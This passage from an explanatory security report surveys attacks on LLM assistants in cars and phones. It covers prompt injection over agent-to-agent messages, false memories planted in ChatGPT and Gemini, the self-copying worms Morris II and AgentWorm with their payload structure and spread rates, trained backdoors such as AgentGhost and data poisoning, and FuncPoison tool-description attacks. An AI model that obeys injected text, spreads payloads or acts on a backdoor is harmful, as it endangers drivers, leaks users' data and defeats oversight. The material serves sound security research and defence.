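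Opening a channel takes no extra effort if the assistant is already talking to the attacker's agent. The tool searches for the poison path that takes the least effort, and runs a separate search for the shortest chain of triggers when it needs one.

The costs don't measure the chance of success. The tool treats every link as equally easy to exploit, although some models resist injection better than others. The paper also describes how the tool handles assistants that check for new email by themselves, but later lists them among the cases the tool leaves out. This inconsistency matters because a payload sent to such an assistant could take effect without the driver saying anything.

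One of the paper's diagrams shows another kind of attack, in which a manipulated WhatsApp message persuades the driver to give the assistant a harmful command herself. A check for outside instructions in the assistant's context could miss this attack because the command really does come from the driver.

### Messages from other companies' assistants

An attack through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) can deliver its payload over the "respond" link. For example, after a driver's assistant contacts a restaurant's agent about a table, that agent can send text containing the payload back to the car.

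A2A secures this exchange with two common web technologies, HTTPS and OAuth 2.0. HTTPS encrypts the messages and lets the car confirm which server it has reached. OAuth 2.0 tokens prove that a program has permission to contact another. Neither prevents the restaurant's agent from sending a malicious instruction.

Stappen and colleagues found that, under the A2A specification, status messages, metadata and the names and descriptions of generated files can carry unrestricted text, so an instruction can be placed there as well as in the main reply. The false engine warning in their table arrives through A2A. A driver who heard it in her assistant's familiar voice might reasonably assume it came from the car's sensors.

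The attacker might not need the restaurant's password. If the restaurant's agent reads notes that customers leave with their bookings, the attacker could plant a payload in one, and the agent might pass it on under its own valid identity. An identity check would still help the carmaker find and block that agent, but only after the message had reached the car. Stappen and colleagues don't name any production car that uses A2A.

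### Distraction and the 27-second figure

A false warning could be dangerous even if the driver doesn't believe it, because she has to think about it while driving. Stappen and colleagues write that a voice interaction can slow the recovery of attention for up to 27 seconds after it ends.

That figure comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015), a study by David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah. They tested the voice systems of ten 2015 car models with 257 drivers, who called contacts, dialled numbers and chose music while driving. The researchers rated mental workload from 1, for driving alone, to 5, for a demanding test of arithmetic and memory. The systems scored between 2.37 and 4.58. In earlier research, a typical phone conversation had scored 2.3. A week of practice with the systems helped only slightly.

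Distraction lingered for up to 27 seconds in the study, and according to Insurance Journal's *Using Hands-Free Technology While Driving Is 'Surprisingly' Risky* (2015), that maximum applied to the worst-performing systems. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 825 metres in that time, so even a shorter lapse could matter. But the researchers measured workload and lingering distraction rather than crashes, and no one was attacking the drivers.

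These systems also predate assistants built on language models. A newer assistant may be less tiring because the driver doesn't have to remember set phrases, or more tiring because the conversation lasts longer. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that intuitive systems with short tasks caused less distraction. An attacker would want the opposite, such as an assistant that kept asking questions and might never give the driver time to recover.

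### What separates the assistant from the brakes

The small computers that control a modern car's engine, brakes and steering exchange short messages over an internal network, commonly a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. The basic CAN design cannot verify who sent a message, so if an attacker can put the right message on the network, a brake controller may treat it as genuine.

Carmakers try to keep the infotainment system, which handles the screen, music and navigation, separate from the driving controls. They can put the two on different networks joined by a gateway, a computer that passes only approved messages. The separation can't be complete, because the infotainment system has to exchange some information with the rest of the car. When a driver asks the assistant for more heat, for example, the request must reach the climate system.

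A gateway would do little against an injected order to turn up the heating, because the message is on the approved list and comes from the expected computer. This is another case of the confused deputy. The gateway does protect the brakes, as long as no message the assistant can send will operate them. To control a driving function, an attacker would need a conventional software flaw as well as the injected text, unless the carmaker had connected the assistant to that function.

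In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee's Uconnect infotainment system over the mobile network. The system's main processor couldn't send arbitrary messages to the CAN bus, but a neighbouring chip could, and it accepted altered software without verifying its source. Through that chip, they interfered with the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The attack didn't involve a language model, but it showed that a boundary designed to separate infotainment from the driving controls could fail in the finished car.

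A more recent case bypassed the infotainment system. IT-Online reports that at a 2025 conference, the security company Kaspersky described an audit of a car manufacturer, which the article does not name. The auditors started with a flaw in a contractor's public website and gained control of the manufacturer's telematics, the system that exchanges data with its cars. They could then install altered software in a car's communication unit, which had access to the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. An attacker could have switched off the engine while the car was moving. A strong barrier around the assistant would not have prevented this, because the attack came through another connected computer.

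Newer cars may also depend on software for the separation. A single chip can run several systems, with a program called a hypervisor keeping them apart. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 180 flaws in software for automotive chips that combine processing, communication and security. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) warns that flaws can appear at any layer, including the hypervisor itself.

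Breaking into the infotainment system doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the rest of the car. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, researchers combined two flaws to take full control of the infotainment software in an up-to-date Tesla, according to Dennemeyer's *Cybersecurity in Mobility* (2026). They had to plug something into a USB port, and the newsletter describes no access to the brakes or steering.

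### Where the known flaws are

In a study in *Software Quality Journal*, Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. External software, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of them, and software built into the vehicle for 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz. The external share was nearly three times as high as in earlier research.

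New Atlas reports in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that about 45% of the flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. The researchers also found 827 vulnerable libraries (reusable pieces of code) in 20 open-source projects connected with car software. A flaw in one popular library can affect several manufacturers.

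These numbers don't measure how many cars an attacker could take over. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* points out that a vulnerable library in a project doesn't mean every related car has an exploitable version. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. Basu told reporters that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to the driving controls.

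The study covers reports only up to September 2024, before several of the current assistants reached drivers, so it is weak evidence about prompt injection. It is more useful as a guide to the conventional flaws that an attacker might combine with prompt injection. Many of these were familiar web weaknesses, including SQL injection. Basu recommends separating driving systems from infotainment and other connected functions, which suggests that this separation is not yet reliably in place across carmakers.

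### Taking over the car or deceiving the driver

Some researchers consider loss of control the main danger. The University of Gothenburg's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* introduces the study of 413 flaws with a warning about hackers who want to take over the driving remotely. The Jeep and Kaspersky cases support this view well, at least for conventional attacks.

Attackers could influence a car's driving more directly if manufacturers let language models make driving decisions. Planted road signs have already misled research models. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested a model that received text descriptions of surrounding traffic and predicted a vehicle's path over the next four seconds. When they slightly altered one detail about a neighbouring vehicle, such as its sideways speed, the error in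 the predicted positions rose by 29%, and a standard score for predicting lane changes fell by 12%.

In that experiment, the attacker supplied false measurements rather than commands. To do the same, a real attacker would have to tamper with sensors or with data sent between vehicles. The test used recorded motorway traffic and an older model, Llama 2, so it doesn't show what would happen in a production car.

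Stappen and colleagues give more attention to harms that don't require control of the driving systems, including distraction, deception and loss of data. A car's location can reveal where its owner lives and when she is away. According to New Atlas, private information is a far more common target than steering or brakes. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online. The article reports no known malicious use. Poorly protected cloud credentials exposed the data, but attackers could also get such data through an assistant with access to it. The Polish technology site Chip.pl also warns that attackers could manipulate in-car assistants into revealing confidential information.

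Focus.ua's *Программное обеспечение автомобилей имеет сотни уязвимостей* describes how the company Fortify Labs hacked the BYD Shark 6 and gained access to its location, phone calls, headlights and wipers. Switching off the headlights at night would endanger the driver even though she could still steer and brake.

With the assistants now on sale, distraction, deception and data loss are more plausible dangers than loss of control of the car, because attackers can cause them using functions the assistants already have. They are still serious, since a distracted driver can kill someone. Loss of control would become a more immediate concern if carmakers connected the assistant to driving functions, or if an attacker combined an injection with a flaw that gave access to the CAN bus.

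As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated prompt injection against the built-in assistant of a production car. Carmakers or security companies may have run tests that they haven't published. In *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences*, the security company VicOne describes a hypothetical attack in which a car's assistant reads out a message containing a hidden prompt. Stappen and colleagues leave tests on production systems to future work.

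The closest demonstrations on a real product are the attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations and phone notifications. A driver who uses her phone's assistant in the car may be exposed to the same kind of attack, whichever assistant is built into the car. But those results don't show that BMW's or Volkswagen's assistant would follow the same injected instructions.

### Rules made for predictable systems

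Two sets of rules shape how carmakers deal with these threats. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, covers how to manage cybersecurity while designing and maintaining a vehicle. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must have a cybersecurity management system to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model. The European Union has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

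The standard is often voluntary, according to *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (Help Net Security, 2025), but it gives carmakers a recognised way to prepare for the regulation. In the article, David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who runs the security company Mayhem, says manufacturers he has spoken to reduce Regulation 155 to writing a report. He also says Audi shipped cars with known software vulnerabilities at least until 2024. He is criticising how companies apply the regulation, so stricter wording alone might not solve the problem.

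ISO/SAE 21434 includes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe how someone could harm it and trace the possible attack paths. They then rate each attack's impact and difficulty to decide which risks to reduce.

Stappen and colleagues argue that TARA was made for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces and doesn't account for the changing, probabilistic behaviour of generative AI. An ordinary window controller accepts a short list of messages, and engineers can test its response to each one. An assistant, by contrast, accepts any sentence in many languages, and its response to the same sentence can vary. If it runs in the cloud, its operator can also replace the model after the car has passed its tests.

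The procedure can still be useful for assistants. Nassi and colleagues adapted a car security method to rate the attacks on Gemini, although they had to rely heavily on judgement. Stappen and colleagues keep TARA's separation between the thing at risk and the attack path, and add human interests and triggers.

However, AgentHeLLM doesn't provide the missing probabilities. A carmaker could use it to discover a path through which a restaurant's agent could control the car's windows. To learn how often an attack along that path succeeds, engineers would have to attack the actual assistant many times and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

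## Infections that last and spread

When a conversation ends, the assistant loses its short-term memory, along with any payload in it. A payload lasts longer if it is stored somewhere the assistant will read again. It can also spread if the assistant sends a copy to someone whose assistant reads it.

### Where a payload can wait

An email, a calendar entry or a shared document can hold a payload for months. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because the payload does nothing until a request makes the assistant fetch that item. They say a payload in long-term memory instead returns in every later conversation, although it would return less predictably in an assistant that loads only the notes relevant to each request.

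Gemini can repeat a scheduled action at a set time, so a task planted by an attacker could run even on days when the owner doesn't speak to the assistant.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a sequence that fits all these cases:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here f is the place where the attacker's text is stored, and ≺ means "comes before". The text is written to f (W), and the assistant later reads f into its context (R) and then takes a risky action (A). In ordinary computer security, the main risk of reading a file is leaking secrets, while writing can corrupt a system. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be the more dangerous step for assistants, because text in the context can affect every later tool call.

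### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In September 2024 Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to treat its user as 102 years old, according to Techzine. Google and other developers then restricted changes to long-term memory. Brodt and colleagues also list SpAIware, an attack from the same month. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then kept leaking data in later conversations.

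Rehberger planted false memories in Gemini too, using a document he asked it to process. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates this demonstration to February 2025. At the time, only paying subscribers had the memory feature. The companies have since changed the versions tested in both cases.

The calendar attacks of 2025 could open windows and start video calls, but they could not make Gemini save a memory or schedule a recurring action. Or Yair of SafeBreach suspected that Google had put a stricter check on these features. His later attack through phone notifications got past it by using a "yes" the user had meant for a different question.

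In one test, Gemini saved the user's name as "Danny". In another, it created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach reported both results to Google in August 2025, about three months before Google fixed the flaw.

A wrong name does little harm, but it shows that a stranger's message could change the memory. The daily task is more worrying. The original payload arrived in a message, so if Gemini read new messages every evening, an attacker might be able to send new instructions each day without waiting for the owner to ask for her messages. SafeBreach doesn't describe a test of this and gives no success rate for either attack.

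### Companies that plant themselves in memory

People outside research are also trying to plant memories. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Most examples in Microsoft's post only name a website as a trusted source, but in the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to store whole passages of marketing copy, including product features and selling points.

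A company doesn't need much skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins. Their promoters describe them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

Such a note could influence an answer weeks later. Someone who had clicked a button on a cryptocurrency site might ask her assistant where to invest her savings and have no reason to connect its recommendation with the click. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site might extend that trust to comments left there by strangers. An advertisement stored in memory could therefore make the assistant more likely to follow more harmful instructions written by someone else.

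These dangers are scenarios Microsoft describes, and it doesn't report that anyone lost money. Its count covers only links in emails, so it would have missed other buttons. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its assistant, Copilot.

### One account on several devices

SafeBreach says Gemini's long-term memory belongs to the user's whole Google Workspace account, so a false memory planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker. The memory doesn't have to copy itself to reach these devices, because they would all read the same one.

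This could make the note more dangerous, because an assistant's tools depend on the device. An instruction that the phone can't carry out might have no effect until another device reads it. SafeBreach states that the other devices could be affected, but describes no test on them and doesn't mention cars.

If the driver signs in to a car whose assistant loads notes from the same account, the assistant would load the false note too. A carmaker's assistant that keeps separate notes would not receive it, but could still read a payload in a calendar or inbox that the driver had connected. Two assistants that share an account don't necessarily share a memory, since a company may let the car use the account only for music or navigation.

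### How Morris II copied itself

To reach other people, a payload has to get into something the assistant sends. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed how this could happen among email assistants. They named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. In a later version of the paper, presented at the CCS security conference, they call it RAGworm (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025).

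The new name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant stores each of the owner's emails in a database, along with a list of numbers that represents its content. When she wants to write something, software finds the stored emails whose numbers are closest to those of her draft or the message she is answering, and adds them to the model's context.

Morris II spreads in four steps:

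1. The attacker sends an email containing the payload, and the recipient's assistant stores it.
2. The recipient asks for help with another email. The assistant retrieves related messages, including the attacker's.
3. The model writes the new email, but adds private details from the other messages and a copy of the payload.
4. The recipient sends the email, and the next person's assistant stores it.

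Cohen and colleagues write the third step like this, where G is the model and ‖ joins pieces of text:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ suf₂

The payload has three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to repeat the text, and an instruction to do something harmful, which in this case produces the private details. Ordinary text comes before and after the payload. Because all three parts reappear in the output, the new email can make the next assistant repeat the text and carry out the harmful instruction too.

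The researchers built their own email assistant and gave it 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. With 20 emails in the context, the assistant retrieved the malicious email, copied the payload and leaked something private about 20% of the time when it answered a message or expanded a draft. It did so less often when it wrote an email from a subject line alone.

The main obstacle was getting the assistant to retrieve the malicious email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the malicious email 77.1% of the time if the email began with Wikipedia's opening paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it began with a greeting. Choosing 70% of the emails at random would have included it 70% of the time, almost as often as the Enron version.

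Once the email was in the context, the model nearly always followed its instructions. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues passed the payload along chains of 20 employees, placing it in the context each time. The model copied it exactly and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th employee. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. They ran most of the tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

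The worm can't choose who receives an email, so the private details go to the owner's correspondents, not to the attacker. The details also appear in the draft, where the owner may notice them. An attacker could make the payload invisible, but not the stolen details.

Cohen and colleagues call the Morris II worm "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. That paper treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one has spread through public email. Cohen and colleagues avoided testing the worm on existing products in case it escaped.

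### Worms among agents that message each other

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes two other experiments, in which AI agents communicated directly. In Agent Smith, one doctored image spread a jailbreak to almost all of up to a million simulated agents as they chatted in pairs. In Prompt Infection, agents within a single system passed a payload to one another. Brodt and colleagues also list ZombieAgent, a January 2026 demonstration against ChatGPT that combined a planted memory with self-copying.

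Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a worm on OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on the owner's computer and connects it to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to the OpenClaw project's own data, more than 40,000 copies of the software were active in April 2026. Each agent can edit its files of standing instructions, which it loads at the start of every session.

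The attack begins with a message in a group chat that presents the payload as part of the agent's setup. If the agent saves the payload in its instruction file, the payload runs the next time the agent starts and makes the agent pass it on when posting in a chat. The researchers tried delivering the payload through a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, and the text of the chat message itself.

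They ran 2,250 trials with five language models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the payload, carried it out after a restart and included it in a later message. The overall success rate was 63%, with individual models ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through add-ons succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for chat text and 51% for web pages. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, which helped the attacker. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% by the end of the trial.

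No agent removed the payload on its own. In a separate test, the payload was still in the instruction file after five restarts in all 90 trials. The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five agents. The average chain was 4.8 agents long when the infection spread through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through chat text. A link or an add-on delivers the same file every time, but a model that retypes the text may paraphrase it, and the instructions gradually become vaguer.

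Blocking the commands in the payload did not stop the worm, because agents that could no longer run them still saved the payload and passed it on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". Running the agents' tools in an isolated container did stop the worm, because changes to the instruction file disappeared when the session ended.

Zha and Wang used scheduled tasks to spread a worm without any human action after the first message. They tested three agent frameworks, whose names they are withholding while the developers fix the flaws. Some of these agents start up at regular intervals, read a file of tasks and carry them out. A payload in that file made an agent post a message to a shared chat, where another agent read and saved it. The worm infected three agents in a row, both within each framework and across different frameworks.

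Their results are harder to judge than those for OpenClaw. They report 100% success with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without saying how many trials they ran. They also found that models were more likely to obey text from a task file than text from one describing the agent's identity or rules, but they give no figures.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that breaks into computers on a test network, using a language model to devise an attack for each one. It spreads by copying software to the next machine, unlike Morris II and its successors, which copy text to the next assistant.

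The agents in these experiments could rewrite their own instructions and post in group chats unprompted, which would help any worm. Gemini's recurring task resembles the scheduled tasks that Zha and Wang exploited, but SafeBreach did not show Gemini passing a payload to another person.

### When an outbreak grows

Whether a worm dies out depends on how many new infections each one causes. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an infected phone assistant sends a message to 50 contacts. The assistants of 30% of them read it, 10% of those assistants obey it, and half of the ones that obey pass it on. If an infection counts only when the assistant passes the message on, the average number of new infections is

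50 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.75

Each round is smaller than the last. If the attacker starts with 100 infected assistants, they infect 75 more, who infect about 56, and the outbreak ends after roughly 400 infections in all. Now suppose that 20% obey:

50 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1.5

The same 100 assistants now infect 150 others, then 225, and the tenth round alone adds more than 5,700. The outbreak grows when more than about 13.3% obey, because 50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 7.5, and 1 ÷ 7.5 is about 0.133. A small improvement in an assistant's defences could therefore end an outbreak, and a company that runs the assistant in the cloud could make it for all its users at once.

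Real contacts overlap, so many people would receive the message from several friends, and growth would slow as fewer uninfected assistants remained. A lasting infection would spread faster: if the payload stayed in memory and sent the message to everyone a second time, with the same chances of success, the average number of assistants infected by each one would rise from 0.75 to almost 1.5.

The table compares the invented figures with the nearest measurements.

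| Quantity | Invented figure | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who receive the message | 50 | None; Zhang and colleagues assumed 5 in each round of contact |
| Assistants that read it | 30% | Morris II measured retrieval from a test mailbox, but not how many people use such an assistant |
| Assistants that obey | 10% or 20% | OpenClaw agents saved the payload in 64% to 96% of trials, depending on the model |
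| Assistants that pass it on | 50% | About 85% to 99% of the OpenClaw agents that had saved it |

The last row is the ratio of two rates that Zhang and colleagues report. They multiplied their overall success rates by the assumed five contacts, which gave 2.0 (5 × 0.40) to 4.2 (5 × 0.84) new infections in one round. In their model, an infected agent keeps spreading the worm until someone cleans it. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round, 95% to 97% of 40,000 agents would be infected at any time, compared with 37% to 58% if they cleaned half.

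The prediction assumes that all the agents are equally easy to reach and infect. With one contact per round instead of five, and half the infected agents cleaned each round, the outbreak died out. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because the payload would stand out less in busy chats, some owners would have changed the default settings, and people might notice an odd request and step in.

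The last step, sending the message, is especially uncertain for phone assistants. An OpenClaw agent can post a message by itself, but the owner of an email assistant like the one in Cohen and colleagues' Morris II study sees the draft before it goes out. The researchers sent every draft on automatically in their chains, so they didn't measure how many people would notice a strange paragraph and delete it.

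## Backdoors in the model and its components

The payloads described so far are text that someone who knows where to look can find in a calendar, an inbox or a file of saved notes. A backdoor trained into the model's weights leaves no such text. Instead of changing the model, an attacker can also tamper with a component it relies on, such as its list of tools.

### How a model learns a trigger

Much of an assistant's training data consists of pairs of an input and the right response. To train a phone assistant to use tools, a company might include a pair with a request for a ten-minute timer and a call to the timer tool. An attacker who can alter the data could add an odd phrase to a small share of such requests and change the responses so that they also send the phone's location to a stranger. The phrase is called the trigger, and each altered pair is a poisoned example.

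During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the listed responses more probable. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

sum over clean pairs of [−log P(right response | request)] + sum over poisoned pairs of [−log P(attacker's response | request with trigger)]

The total loss is lowest when the model learns to send the location only if the phrase is present, because always sending it would raise the loss on the clean pairs and never sending it would raise the loss on the poisoned pairs. The clean pairs therefore help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

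A device maker that buys the finished model will probably test it on ordinary requests, and the model will pass. The maker doesn't know the trigger phrase, and trying a similar one may not reveal the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. The models rarely switched when given a similar-looking string.

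### Phone agents that add a step

Training a screen-operating agent is expensive, so many people download one that is already trained. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hidden Ghost Hand* that OS-Atlas, a freely available agent model, took 17 hours to train on 32 large graphics processors. They consider a supplier who trains a backdoor into such a model and then offers it to others.

The AgentGhost attack requires certain words in the user's request and a certain event during the task. In one version, if the request mentions a shopping cart and the task has gone on for long enough, the agent emails the phone's model, Android version and serial number to the attacker, then continues the shopping task. In another, the agent deletes the contents of a folder if the user asks for a new app and the agent has already scrolled. A tester who typed the right words would see nothing unless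 the required event also occurred.

Cheng and colleagues took recorded phone tasks from two public collections, AndroidControl and AITZ, and altered 10% of the steps that met both conditions. After training on this data, OS-Atlas-Base-7B chose the attacker's action in at least 99.7% of triggered steps. The attack was much weaker when they altered 1% or less. Their training method also pushes the model's internal representations of the different triggers apart, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 99.9%, so this added little to the success rate.

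Backdoors cruder than AgentGhost made the agent worse at ordinary steps. One that used a fixed sentence as its trigger lowered the share of ordinary steps where the agent chose the right type of action from 97.0% to 74.6%, which a buyer would probably notice. With AgentGhost, the share was 96.1%.

In one of the three tests, AgentGhost reduced ordinary performance by more than the 1% stated in the abstract. The agent in that test had only the user's overall goal to work from, and its share of correct action types fell from 86.0% to 82.9%, with a larger drop for scrolling, from 85.6% to 70.8%. Someone with a clean copy of the model could spot that difference, but a buyer who receives only the altered model has nothing to compare it with.

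In the tests, the model gave its next action for recorded screens, so no phone leaked anything. The harmful commands also use Android's debugging tool, so the agent would need access to that tool on the phone.

Guo and colleagues, whose MIRAGE study planted text in reviews and comments, argue that backdoor research overstates attackers' abilities by assuming they can tamper with training data or weights. This objection is fair if the attacker is a stranger writing reviews, but weaker if the attacker is a dishonest supplier or a contractor who prepares training data.

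### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a visual trigger with a linguistic one. The visual trigger is graffiti on a wall in view of the car's cameras, which an image generator added to the training images. The linguistic trigger is a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. When both are present, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance.

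They attacked two versions of DriveVLM, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. These models answer questions about street scenes and don't drive a car. The table gives the attack success rates, including those for backdoors trained with only one of the triggers:

| Trigger and model | 2.5% of data poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, smaller model | 75% | 85% | 100% |
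| Both, larger model | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Graffiti only, smaller model | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Graffiti only, larger model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Language only, smaller model | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Language only, larger model | 95% | 90% | 100% |

The change of language accounts for most of the trigger's effect. In the larger model, it worked better alone than with graffiti when 2.5% of the data was poisoned. Small differences between the rates mean little, though. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 triggered questions.

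At most 0.56% of clean questions set off the combined backdoor by accident, but this figure doesn't show whether a driver's question in Chinese would set it off with no graffiti in sight. If Chinese alone were enough, the backdoor would be hard to hide in a car sold in China.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor improved the models' ordinary answers, but their scores are mixed. In the smaller model, BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5. Another measure of wording, CIDEr, fell from 3.20 to about 3.07. A buyer who checked these scores would see no clear sign of the backdoor. The scores measure the wording of answers, so the backdoor's effect on a car's driving is unknown.

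### How few poisoned documents are enough

Someone who controls a company's fine-tuning data can easily poison 10% of it, but an outsider can't do the same to the web pages in a model's original training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and was intended to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

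At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, it was 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo poisoned examples that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean data for Llama grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

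Writing gibberish is much simpler than searching someone's email and sending it to a stranger. The study also did not test whether backdoors from the original training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

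In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 250 poisoned documents failed to give agents a backdoor that survived further training. The attack's success rate afterward was 0% in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although each setting had only one run.

The effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which clean data made poisoning more effective. The target behaviour was to answer a user called Michael in German. Gemma-3-4b-it never did so after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but did so 92% of the time in one run with 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect again. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during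 training.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers comments posted on public web pages and estimates that an attempt has a 0.13% chance of ending up there. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages

The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million and describes this as feasible with automated commenting. That makes the delivery plausible, but it is much less certain what 250 comments could teach a modern assistant to do.

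### FuncPoison and the doctored tool list

A compromised component can mislead an unaltered model. An assistant chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) exploited this in two experimental driving systems, AgentDriver and AgentThink, where several language-model agents share a library of functions. The attacker can change the library but has no access to the models' weights or operator instructions.

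In AgentDriver, the attack works in three steps:

1. The agent responsible for perception reads the list of functions. The malicious function's description contains a sample call in the format the model has learned to produce, and the model tends to copy it.
2. The function returns a false result, such as a report that there are no obstacles.
3. The agents that handle memory, reasoning and planning treat the result as fact, and the planner works out a path from it.

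The sample call makes the attack reliable. Agents called a function with an ordinary description 18.3% of the time and one with a misleading description 34.5% of the time. Adding a sample call raised the rate to 98%.

Long and Li compared the planned paths with the paths human drivers took in recorded traffic. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision or strayed too far from the human driver's.

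| Measure | AgentDriver, no attack | AgentDriver, attacked | AgentThink, no attack | AgentThink, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path | 1.46 m | 10.52 m | 1.57 m | 9.86 m |
| Paths that hit something | 0.25% | 4.58% | 0.31% | 3.57% |
| "Success" with a 3 m limit | 15.5% | 86.3% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| "Success" with a 6 m limit | 2.5% | 82.3% | 2.4% | 79.5% |

With the 3-metre limit, about one path in six counts as a successful attack even when there is no attack, so the 6-metre figures are a better guide. Most of the altered paths would not have caused a collision.

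According to Long and Li, a single malicious function is enough to mislead the whole system. They tried eight defences, most of which reworded, labelled or added instructions to the text the agents read. The best defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.3% to 78.7%. AgentDriver's agents were fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Neither system drove a car in these tests.

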